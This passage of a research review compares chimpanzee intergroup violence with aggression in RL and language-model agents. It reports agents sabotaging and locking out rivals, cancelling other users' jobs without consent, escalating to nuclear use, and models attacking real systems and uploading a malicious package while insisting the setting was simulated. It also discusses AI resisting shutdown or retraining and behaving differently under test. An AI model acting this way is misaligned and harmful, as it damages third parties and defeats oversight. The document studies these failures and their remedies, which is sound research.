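The weaker side has little to bargain with when the stronger can attack while losing almost nothing. Suppose A now has a 0.99 chance of winning the prize of 100 and would lose only 0.5 by fighting. A can expect 98.5 from an attack, so B can keep at most 1.5 in a deal, however much B would suffer in a fight. If A would also lose 2 by making sure that B keeps to the deal, A does better by attacking.

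B can improve its position by being useful to A. If B's work is worth 10 to A as long as B survives, A will accept 88.5 of the prize instead of 98.5, and B can keep up to 11.5, minus whatever enforcing the deal uses up. A lone chimpanzee at the border has nothing like this to offer the males who catch him, while bonobo neighbours at Kokolopori have more to offer each other.

### Would people and AI systems go to war?

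In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a future in which AI systems have roughly the same power as humanity and different goals. He leaves out much stronger systems because he thinks the model would no longer apply, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong even between rough equals.

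Each side would find it hard to judge its chances of winning a war, because there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from and multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to who would win. Many people might also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so see no need to bargain with them.

AI systems could also become much stronger quickly, so people might doubt that any agreement would last. Some agreements would themselves change the balance of power. Letting AI systems improve themselves would make them stronger, while accepting an off-switch would make them weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power.

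A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side would do best to hold back if it expected the other to, but without familiar limits to agree on, neither can be confident that the other will.

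The paper's biggest assumption is that AI systems would act together as one side. Goldstein describes ways this could happen, from a single very capable system to an AI government, but they could also end up divided, with many of them working for people. He also says little about how much people could learn about an AI system by testing it. They can run copies of it thousands of times and watch what it does, which no government can do with an enemy army. This could reduce the uncertainty, unless the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

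The same control makes it harder for AI systems to trust people. A system that accepts a deal may have no guarantee that its developers won't retrain it the next day. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights, which would increase trade and so make peace more valuable. He also proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. By his reasoning, powerful AI systems would have cause to resist such limits, so setting them would be much easier before the systems had enough power to bargain.

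### Spite

So far, neither side has cared what happens to the other. A spiteful agent will accept a loss to make a rival worse off. We can model this by subtracting s times the rival's payoff from the agent's own. If s is 0.5, the agent will give up 1 unit of its own payoff to reduce its rival's by anything more than 2.

In the original bargaining example, fighting was worth 70 to A and 10 to B. If A has an s of 1, it values a fight at 70 − 10 = 60. It values a division that gives it x at x − (100 − x), so it now insists on at least 80 instead of 70. Spite on A's side alone narrows the range of deals but never eliminates it, since even an extremely spiteful A would accept 90, the most B will give up.

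If both have an s of 1, the only deal left is 80 for A and 20 for B. In this example, a deal exists only if the two values of s multiply to 1 or less. If both values are above 1, A and B will fight even though each knows the other's strength and trusts its promises.

A little spite matters much more when attackers risk little and nobody is bargaining. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, a much larger party lost only 0.5 by fighting, while its victim could lose nearly 20. An s of just over 0.025 would be enough to make the attack worthwhile, even if the attackers gained nothing else. Land, food and safety could be enough to explain chimpanzee killings without spite. But the example shows why even a slight dislike of rivals would be dangerous in an agent that can attack with almost no loss to itself.

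Training could produce something like spite if it rewards agents for doing better than others rather than for doing well. Suppose an agent's reward is its own score minus the average score of its rivals, and it can give up 1 point to reduce one rival's score by 5. With a single rival, this raises its reward by 4. With ten rivals, it lowers their average by only 0.5, so the agent's reward falls by 0.5. Contests between two agents therefore encourage harm to rivals much more than contests among many. For the same reason, selection rarely favours spite in a large population, where most of the benefit of harming one animal goes to that animal's other competitors.

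When an agent's reward depends on outscoring a rival, harming that rival is simply a way to earn more reward. The agent becomes spiteful if it keeps giving up reward to harm others after their scores have stopped affecting its own. Researchers could test for this by training some agents on relative scores and others on their own scores alone, then letting both groups give up some reward to harm a stranger, with nothing to gain from doing so.

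## Reinforcement learners competing for scarce resources

In a simulation, experimenters can set the amount of food and how much an agent loses by attacking, which nobody could do at Gombe or Ngogo. In the most useful experiments, agents start by acting at random and earn reward only for collecting food, so any aggression they develop must come from training.

### Two agents and a patch of apples

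In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. The agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. A new apple appears some time after an agent takes the old one. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit.

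The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long agents that were hit stayed out of the game, and measured how often agents fired after 40 million steps of training. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were nearly always increases. *MAgent* (2017) describes similar behaviour in a world with many more agents and limited food, where nearby agents tried to kill each other.

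### How apples reinforce the beam

The learning algorithm, a deep Q-network, estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. It repeatedly moves that estimate towards the reward the agent just got plus the estimated value of the best next action, which is reduced by 1% for the delay.

Suppose an agent can expect 5 apples once its rival is gone, but only 4 while the rival remains. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a shot that removes the rival is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, while a step that collects nothing and leaves the rival in place is worth 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. The algorithm will come to favour the shot, although the shot itself earns nothing. Early in training the agents choose among eight actions at random, so they sometimes hit each other, and the algorithm can learn from the apples that follow.

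Hunting a rival is worthwhile only if the rival stays away long enough. Suppose an agent collects one apple every ten steps when alone and one every twenty when a rival is around. During a ten-step hunt, the agent misses out on half an apple. If the rival then stays away for 25 steps, the agent collects 1.25 extra apples, so the hunt is worthwhile. If the rival returns after five steps, the agent collects only 0.25 extra apples, less than it missed during the hunt. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the agent gains nothing by removing a rival.

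Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the "conflict-cost", which is a little misleading because longer removal harms the agent that gets hit but also benefits the shooter. In the Hawk-Dove game, more serious injuries make fights between equals rarer because the value of the prize stays the same, whereas in Gathering, longer removal also makes the prize bigger.

The researchers also paired agents trained in rich settings, which rarely fired, with agents trained in poor ones, which fired often. Where individual and joint interests conflicted, the result was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An agent scored better by being aggressive whatever the other did, but two peaceful agents scored better than two aggressive ones. Two aggressive agents kept removing each other, so each got at least some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none.

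### Bigger networks and more patient agents

Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more often, except where apples were very abundant. This makes sense because the gain from a hit comes over the following steps. An apple 25 steps away keeps 78% of its value if rewards are discounted by 1% per step, but only 7% if they are discounted by 10%.

Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, whereas hitting a moving target takes a larger network to learn. In the researchers' second game, Wolfpack, two agents earn more by catching prey together, and larger networks led to more cooperation. Extra capacity seems to help with whichever strategy is harder to carry out, rather than making agents more violent in general. In Gathering, agents that learned from a larger store of past play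 fired less, apparently because the extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

In Gathering, apples always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) makes regrowth depend on how many apples are left nearby. An empty spot with more than four apples close by has a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step. With one or two nearby, the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero. A patch stripped of apples therefore stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. Twelve agents learn independently, and a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps.

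| Training games | Behaviour | Apples collected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 900 | Agents spread out and learn not to use the beam | Close to the highest level reached |
| About 900 to 1,500 | Agents harvest so efficiently that they strip the orchard about halfway through a game | Falls to less than half the starting level |
| After about 1,500 | Agents fight over apples, at first only when these are very scarce and later in times of plenty too | Recovers to slightly above the starting level |

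Fighting let the harvest recover because agents that are out of the game can't pick apples, which gives the orchard time to regrow. Each hit removes an agent for 2.5% of a game, so keeping three of the twelve away on average would take 120 hits per game. When the researchers switched the beam off, agents often stripped the orchard before the game ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the same game, also attributes the recovery to excluding rivals, since the agents had not learned any restraint.

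To see whether an agent would defend an area, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve. That agent kept the others out of a small part of the map and harvested it without exhausting it. The other eleven ranged more widely, stripped the rest of the map and collected fewer apples each. The result looks like a territory. Leaving an apple unpicked helps an agent only if no other agent takes it, so an agent benefits from restraint only if it can keep others out. But this agent had the only weapon, an advantage that no chimpanzee community has over its neighbours.

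When all twelve agents had the beam, the effect on equality depended on the map. The researchers built walls around four regions and varied the number of entrances. With one entrance per region, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did on a map where apples grew back faster in one region than in the others. With several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

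The agents also fought more than was good for them as a group. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam however many others used it, so the only stable outcome was for all to fight. Average rewards were highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

### Does the orchard need violence?

Changing the learning algorithm can change the outcome even when the game and the rewards stay the same. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the earlier pattern with deep Q-networks. But when they used PPO, which is now more common, the agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, even after prolonged training with many settings. This is probably because PPO learns only from recent play, so once agents strip the orchard in every game, they have no examples of anything better. Agents therefore won't necessarily learn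 to exclude rivals, even when they have an incentive to do so.

Caftory and colleagues then replaced the points for apples with a reward based on the whole group's performance. They scored complete games, for example by total harvest, and trained a separate network to predict from each agent's own view which actions led to high-scoring games. Five agents trained on these predictions eventually stopped stripping the orchard. Without being programmed to, one version of the predictor had learned to give less reward for picking an apple with no others around it.

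When the score also included peace (the share of time that agents spent in the game rather than removed from it), the agents became more peaceful without harvesting less. The 2017 agents fought because each earned reward only for its own apples and nothing in training favoured restraint. But this is one game with a perfectly measured goal, and people trying to reward good group behaviour in the real world will seldom have such a clear measure.

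### Changing what an attack brings and costs

If agents fire to have the apples to themselves, they should stop using a beam that doesn't remove rivals. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version of the orchard in which a hit only moves the victim to a random place, where it can keep picking apples. Firing fell towards zero with all but two of the algorithms tested, and the apples lasted until the end of the game. This fits the explanation, but some of these algorithms aim for fair outcomes, which could also have reduced the firing.

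Agents may also fire less at those whose rewards matter to them. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) uses an orchard where an agent loses 1 point when it fires and 50 when it is hit. Each agent also receives a share of the rewards of certain others in a network. If that share is 10%, an agent loses 1 + 5 = 6 points when it hits one of them, but still only 1 when it hits anyone else. Gao and Ventresca found that an agent's aggression varied with which of its connections it valued. Valuing certain agents' rewards slightly resembles belonging to a group, though the network doesn't divide the agents into opposing sides.

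A heavy penalty for both sides can stop clashes without making the outcome equal. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two identical agents had to reach their targets without colliding. One learned to go straight and the other to get out of its way, although they could have shared the detour equally.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a weapon's strength. Its agents evolve instead of learning from reward. Each collects water, energy and a material called biomass, and can produce a slightly altered copy of itself once it has enough. An attack hits every agent in the nine squares in front of the attacker. When a victim dies, its resources stay on the ground, where the killer can eat them.

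Agents had at most 10 health points, and the researchers compared attacks that took 10, 5 or 2.5 of them. They ran each version four times for up to two million steps. At full strength, one attack always killed. Halving the strength considerably reduced attacks per agent and kills per attack, and the population grew. Halving it again made little further difference. With weaker attacks, an agent has to strike several times before it can eat a healthy victim, so selection favours looking for food instead.

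A deadlier weapon therefore led to more attacks, just as longer removal did in Gathering. This seems to contradict the suggestion by Mouginot and colleagues that chimpanzee males fight each other less often than bonobo males because their fights are more dangerous. The difference is that a more powerful attack mostly endangers the victim here, because with the weapon at full strength, whoever strikes first kills before the victim can respond. Eight chimpanzees who catch a lone male are in a similar position to the first striker. None of these experiments varied the attacker's losses while keeping everything else the same, which would be the best test of the imbalance-of-power hypothesis.

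In larger worlds, Bejjani and colleagues also compared blind agents with agents that could see. Those with a view nine squares across attacked about half as often as blind ones but made 0.73 kills per attack, compared with 0.31 for blind agents. They may have evolved to wait for a good opportunity or just wasted fewer attacks on empty squares.

### Teams

There is little good evidence on fighting between groups. Researchers have trained many teams to fight each other, but usually by rewarding them for it. In *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025), for example, one team earns reward when its members reach a target alive, and the other team loses exactly as much. Such games can show how teams learn to fight, but not whether competition for food would make them start.

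Reinforcement learners can learn to attack together. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) reports that in four of its trained teams, members stayed between 2.2 and 3.5 units apart on average, and two or more agents shared in 7.5 to 9.5 kills per game. Their opponents, a team run by a language model, were easy targets because they were more spread out and chose not to attack in 94.7% of their moves. The game also awarded 2 points for each enemy killed in a certain part of the enemy's own area.

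Even teams rewarded for harming each other may hold back when losing is penalised. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, a team's reward rises when its own health improves or the enemy's gets worse. It also gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a defeat. The paper reports, without giving figures, that the penalty for defeat often makes agents avoid combat altogether. The simulator therefore has a rule that the team in training loses if time runs out with both sides equally healthy.

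*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) comes a little closer to the field cases. Two teams of two agents tried to survive in a shrinking safe area, and teammates shared their reward. The agents almost always attacked opponents that came within range, but didn't go looking for them. This resembles an opportunistic attack on a stray neighbour, but the agents may have attacked boxes too, so the behaviour could have been little more than a habit of hitting whatever was near.

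An experiment closer to a chimpanzee raid would need two teams rewarded only for the food they collect. The teams would split into parties that meet by chance, and killing a healthy opponent would take several attackers. Researchers could then vary the food supply and the size of the parties separately to help settle whether hunger or easy opportunities to attack matter more.

### Apples and chimpanzees

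The Gathering results show that scarcity can produce aggression in agents with no violent ancestors and no history of mistreatment by people. Ferguson could cite them as evidence that competition for food is enough to cause aggression, without an inborn tendency to kill. But the agents also attacked more when they gained more by it, as the adaptive account predicts for chimpanzees. Training shaped these agents as selection may have shaped chimpanzees, so we can't learn from the experiments whether selection did so.

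An agent that removes a rival gets extra apples within seconds, so it can learn to fire by trial and error. The benefits at Ngogo came much later, so the experiments are little help in explaining how male chimpanzees could come to attack for such delayed benefits.

Removal is also brief, and the shooter loses almost nothing by it. A removed agent returns to the orchard after 25 steps, having lost only time, so the agents have to keep firing. A chimpanzee community that kills a neighbour's male, by contrast, weakens that neighbour for years. An agent can also remove another from a distance on its own, so it needs no allies and has no reason to count its opponents. An agent that never fires can still benefit when other agents' hits give the orchard time to regrow, but late in training the agents that used the beam did better than those that didn't.

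We also shouldn't expect violence to increase the total food supply in a forest the way it did in the orchard. Unrestrained picking there stopped apples from growing back, but chimpanzees who eat all the fruit on a tree don't normally stop it from fruiting again.

In all these games the designers supplied the weapon. Firing was one of eight actions in the 2017 experiments, so agents acting at random would eventually try it. Without it, an agent could compete only by picking faster. Designers also choose which other agents an agent trains with, which can matter as much as its reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes agents that earned no special reward for aggression but trained alongside others that did. They became fairly aggressive, though they still focused mainly on claiming territory. Young males at Gombe may have learned from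 violent elders in a similar way, though the agents could also have been learning to defend themselves. Agents built on language models start with habits learned from human writing, so they may not need trial and error to learn what a weapon is for.

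## Language-model agents in simulated conflicts

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of human text, including histories of war, books on strategy and stories about starving people who turn on each other. They then train it further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that solve a problem correctly. Whoever uses the model to run an agent adds a prompt that describes the agent's situation and usually its task.

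If a language-model agent attacks another, it may be imitating what people do in similar stories, or it may have been rewarded in training for getting results at others' expense. The prompt may have included an instruction to fight, or the rules may have left the agent no better option. Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If rewording the prompt changes the behaviour while the payoffs stay the same, the payoffs can't fully explain it. If two models consistently behave differently under the same prompt and rules, the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them.

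### Two hungry agents

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a grid where they spend energy to move and die when it runs out. The prompt tells them that they can "attack and kill" other agents to get their energy, but it doesn't tell them to survive.

In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still uses 1 unit per step and moving uses 2, so an agent can make about ten moves before it dies. An agent that kills the other roughly doubles the time it has left to search, and the prompt describes no penalty for attacking. In a separate test, the researchers told a single agent to fetch treasure from the far side of a deadly poison zone.

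| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
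| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

(The sharing figures are for the original wording.)

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have "genuine survival instincts", but a single instinct doesn't explain the table well. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half the trials but always headed into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross the poison, yet it gave energy away in most trials. Payoffs alone can't explain the attacks either, because all eight models faced the same payoffs and only three attacked. The paper also links aggression to larger and stronger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

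GPT-4o attacked less often when the researchers added only the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" and left the payoffs unchanged. If it were just imitating human stories, one might have expected more attacks, since players often kill each other in games. But the samples are tiny. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages for sharing also fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials with the original wording and one of six with the new one. Even if the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 8% of the time.

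Critics of the Gombe research asked whether the bananas had caused the killing, and the same question applies to this prompt. It lists killing among the available actions and explains what an agent gains by it, and the form that agents fill in every turn has a line for naming a victim. The word "kill" seems to matter little, since the agents behaved similarly in preliminary trials without it. A better test would be to leave out the line about attacks and see whether agents still looked for a way to take each other's energy.

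### Nuclear crises in which backing down loses

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of random accidents, which the simulation uses to push an action further up the scale. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of their choices.

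Payne cites earlier work by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several models also tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how researchers framed the crisis. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

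Those rules favour escalation. Each action has a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. For example, a side that uses a single nuclear weapon (450) gains ground against one that launches an all-out conventional attack (100). Concessions have negative numbers, so a side that concedes loses ground unless its rival concedes at least as much. A threat to destroy cities counts as 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon and as 850 afterwards, so a small first strike makes later threats far more effective. The models saw verbal descriptions of the actions and the outcome of each turn, but not the actions' numbers.

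The briefings also discouraged restraint. One warned that backing down would make allies defect, and another said that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Payne suggests that training may have left models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that they acted on the briefings and the results of earlier turns. The two sides also had little to bargain over, since any territory one gained was lost by the other.

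Still, the scenario alone didn't determine the outcome. In the crisis over alliances, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same crisis against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed the most with the circumstances. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne suggests that training on human ratings made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this. That is plausible, but the crises with deadlines also had different stakes, such as an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of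 the stakes. Playing the same crisis with and without a deadline would separate them.

### Ordinary tasks and lower stakes

Extreme scenarios may show what a model can be pushed into without showing how often it misbehaves in ordinary work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026) tested ten models on realistic, low-stakes computer tasks. They looked for cases where an agent broke its instructions to do something useful for many goals, such as preserving itself. They varied how clear the instructions were, what the agent was allowed to do, whether anyone was monitoring it and whether it could finish the task honestly.

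Across 1,680 runs, such behaviour was rare but appeared in most of the models. Two Gemini models produced 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks produced 84.9%, so an average rate across models and tasks would be a poor guide to any one of them. The low rate suggests that the results from starving agents and nuclear crises don't carry over to everyday tasks, although this study measured disobedience, not attacks on rivals.

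Unclear instructions can also make an agent look power-hungry when it is only confused. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected that an earlier finding of self-preservation might result from conflicting instructions. An agent told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may keep working only because it gave the first instruction priority.

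### Does reward training make models seek power?

Agents trained only on reward learned to fire at their rivals when this brought them more apples. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) examined whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue power and self-preservation. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that test for behaviour such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted actions.

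In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. A second model judged the answers.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people or models prefer | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reward for correct answers, for example in maths and coding | 46.1% |
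| At the end of reward training | 11.8% |

A quarter of the model's answers were already instrumental before it had received any reward for correct answers. This supports the idea that models can learn to write about deception and self-preservation from text alone. The share of instrumental answers did not rise steadily during reward training, and it was lower in the final model than in the first. The final model no longer gave instrumental answers on 13 tasks where the first had, and began giving them on three others. In a larger version of the model, the share also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

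The peak is less certain than the decline. A second model judging the same answers agreed with the first judge in only 55% of cases at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If the model wrote longer reasoning late in training, the limit may have cut off more answers before they reached anything instrumental.

More importantly, the reward was for solving problems in which power does not help. A model rewarded for a correct proof has no rival to remove. The result is good evidence against the claim that reward training always makes a model more power-seeking, but it is little evidence of what happens when training rewards a model for beating others.

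### Agents with incompatible jobs

The closest thing to a territorial dispute between language-model agents is an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). On a shared machine, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language. Nobody told them about each other, and only one could succeed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

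With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. In many runs one agent won by locking the others out, and in other runs all but one agent gave up.

The test made a conflict unavoidable, but any agent could have stopped and asked a person which language to use instead of resorting to sabotage. Unlike the survival simulation, which listed attack as an option, the prompt didn't list sabotage. The agents worked out for themselves how to sabotage each other with ordinary system administration tools. This makes the experiment better evidence that competition can lead to aggression without any suggestion from the researchers.

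In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agents ended the dispute by force or never settled it. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them agents first locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result. But these agents were copies of one model, so they may have reached agreement more easily than models from different companies would.

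Competition doesn't always lead to hostility. Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to fix prices almost immediately, and one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Cooperating benefited every seller at the customers' expense, whereas an agent that made peace in the programming dispute usually had to abandon its task.

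In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied disputes that leave more room for compromise. In one of their four environments, between four and 16 researchers each have an agent, and the agents share a computing budget that is too small for everyone's jobs. Agents can cancel or shrink other people's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, including in its own runs, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against those of people.

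Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because cancelling a less important job frees budget for a better one. An act that counts as aggression towards one user can therefore benefit the group. But most of the teams' failures had nothing to do with aggression. Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With Sonnet 5, about two-thirds of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only a tenth did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%.

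### Two groups in a virtual town

None of these disputes was between groups, but in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two groups. Over three simulated days, the researchers repeatedly inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some agents were told that the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, and some that it did both or neither.

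Threats to safety and resources increased hostile actions about twice as much as threats to values did, measured on the statistical model's logarithmic scale. Adding a threat to values made almost no difference when the agents already faced a physical threat. Hostility peaked early and then declined. It was lower in the hour after friendly contact between the groups. The researchers hadn't planned this contact, so it may have reduced hostility or just happened when tensions were already falling.

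The experiment shows that agents become more hostile when they keep reading that another group is dangerous. It can't show whether two groups would come to see each other as dangerous on their own, because the researchers supplied that belief through statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". Human text contains many stories in which people respond to such a feeling with violence, so imitation would be enough to explain the result.

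### Attacks on real systems

Even if agents fight in simulations only because they take them for games, they may not behave better when the harm is real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

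In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Researchers restarted it from various points in the record and edited the evidence. With clearer evidence that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no permission.

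Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. In each run, one copy of a model worked alone, and the investigators found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The models did not treat the companies as rivals and gained nothing by weakening them. The incidents are therefore evidence that an agent can do serious harm without hostility, but not that agents form rival groups.

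The simulations are harder to interpret because models seem to react differently to the idea that a situation isn't real. Calling the situation a game seemed to make GPT-4o less aggressive, while Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify carrying on. Mythos 5 nearly always made peace with copies of itself, yet in later re-creations of the incidents it was the most willing to attack outsiders. In one exercise it took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Good behaviour towards other agents on the same machine is evidently a poor guide to how a model will treat outsiders.

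Agents can also work together against outsiders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attack in which agents used break-in methods that other agents had posted on a shared message board. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. As in a chimpanzee gang attack, the agents could do more together than alone, but they were pooling methods to complete a task rather than fighting a rival group.

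### What made agents behave better

Teams can cause harm even when all their members share one goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch nearly every case and keep treatment cheap, but no program could do both. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

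With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The teams' programs missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it endangered patients, or to try to fix it if they did notice. Across all the models, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

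Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was for the manager to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe. Naming a lead helped with most models even without the document, while the document alone helped less consistently, apparently because it made each programmer more cautious without making anyone check the whole program.

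The same combination worked fairly well for a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, though diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, improved consulting proposals by teams of Claude Opus 4.1. All the teams in the study used Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

A lead agent can also help when each agent serves a different person. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead to a group of agents sharing a computing budget. It had no jobs of its own and directed the others. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of Claude agents serving four or eight users did better than a single agent serving everyone.

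But a remedy has to address the cause of the failure. In another environment, AI personal assistants placed group orders that ignored one user's request, often because an agent had checked out before reading the message about it. When the researchers reran the failed orders and let only a lead agent check out, Claude Opus 5 teams honoured the request 47% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun with no changes. When software blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, they honoured it 73% of the time.

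A safety lead depends on an authority that the whole team accepts, but agents that work for competing companies have no common manager to appoint a lead. They would have to negotiate rules themselves, as the Mythos 5 agents did, or the owner of the shared system would have to limit what each agent can do to the others. In the programming dispute, the owner could have prevented the agents from disabling each other's accounts.
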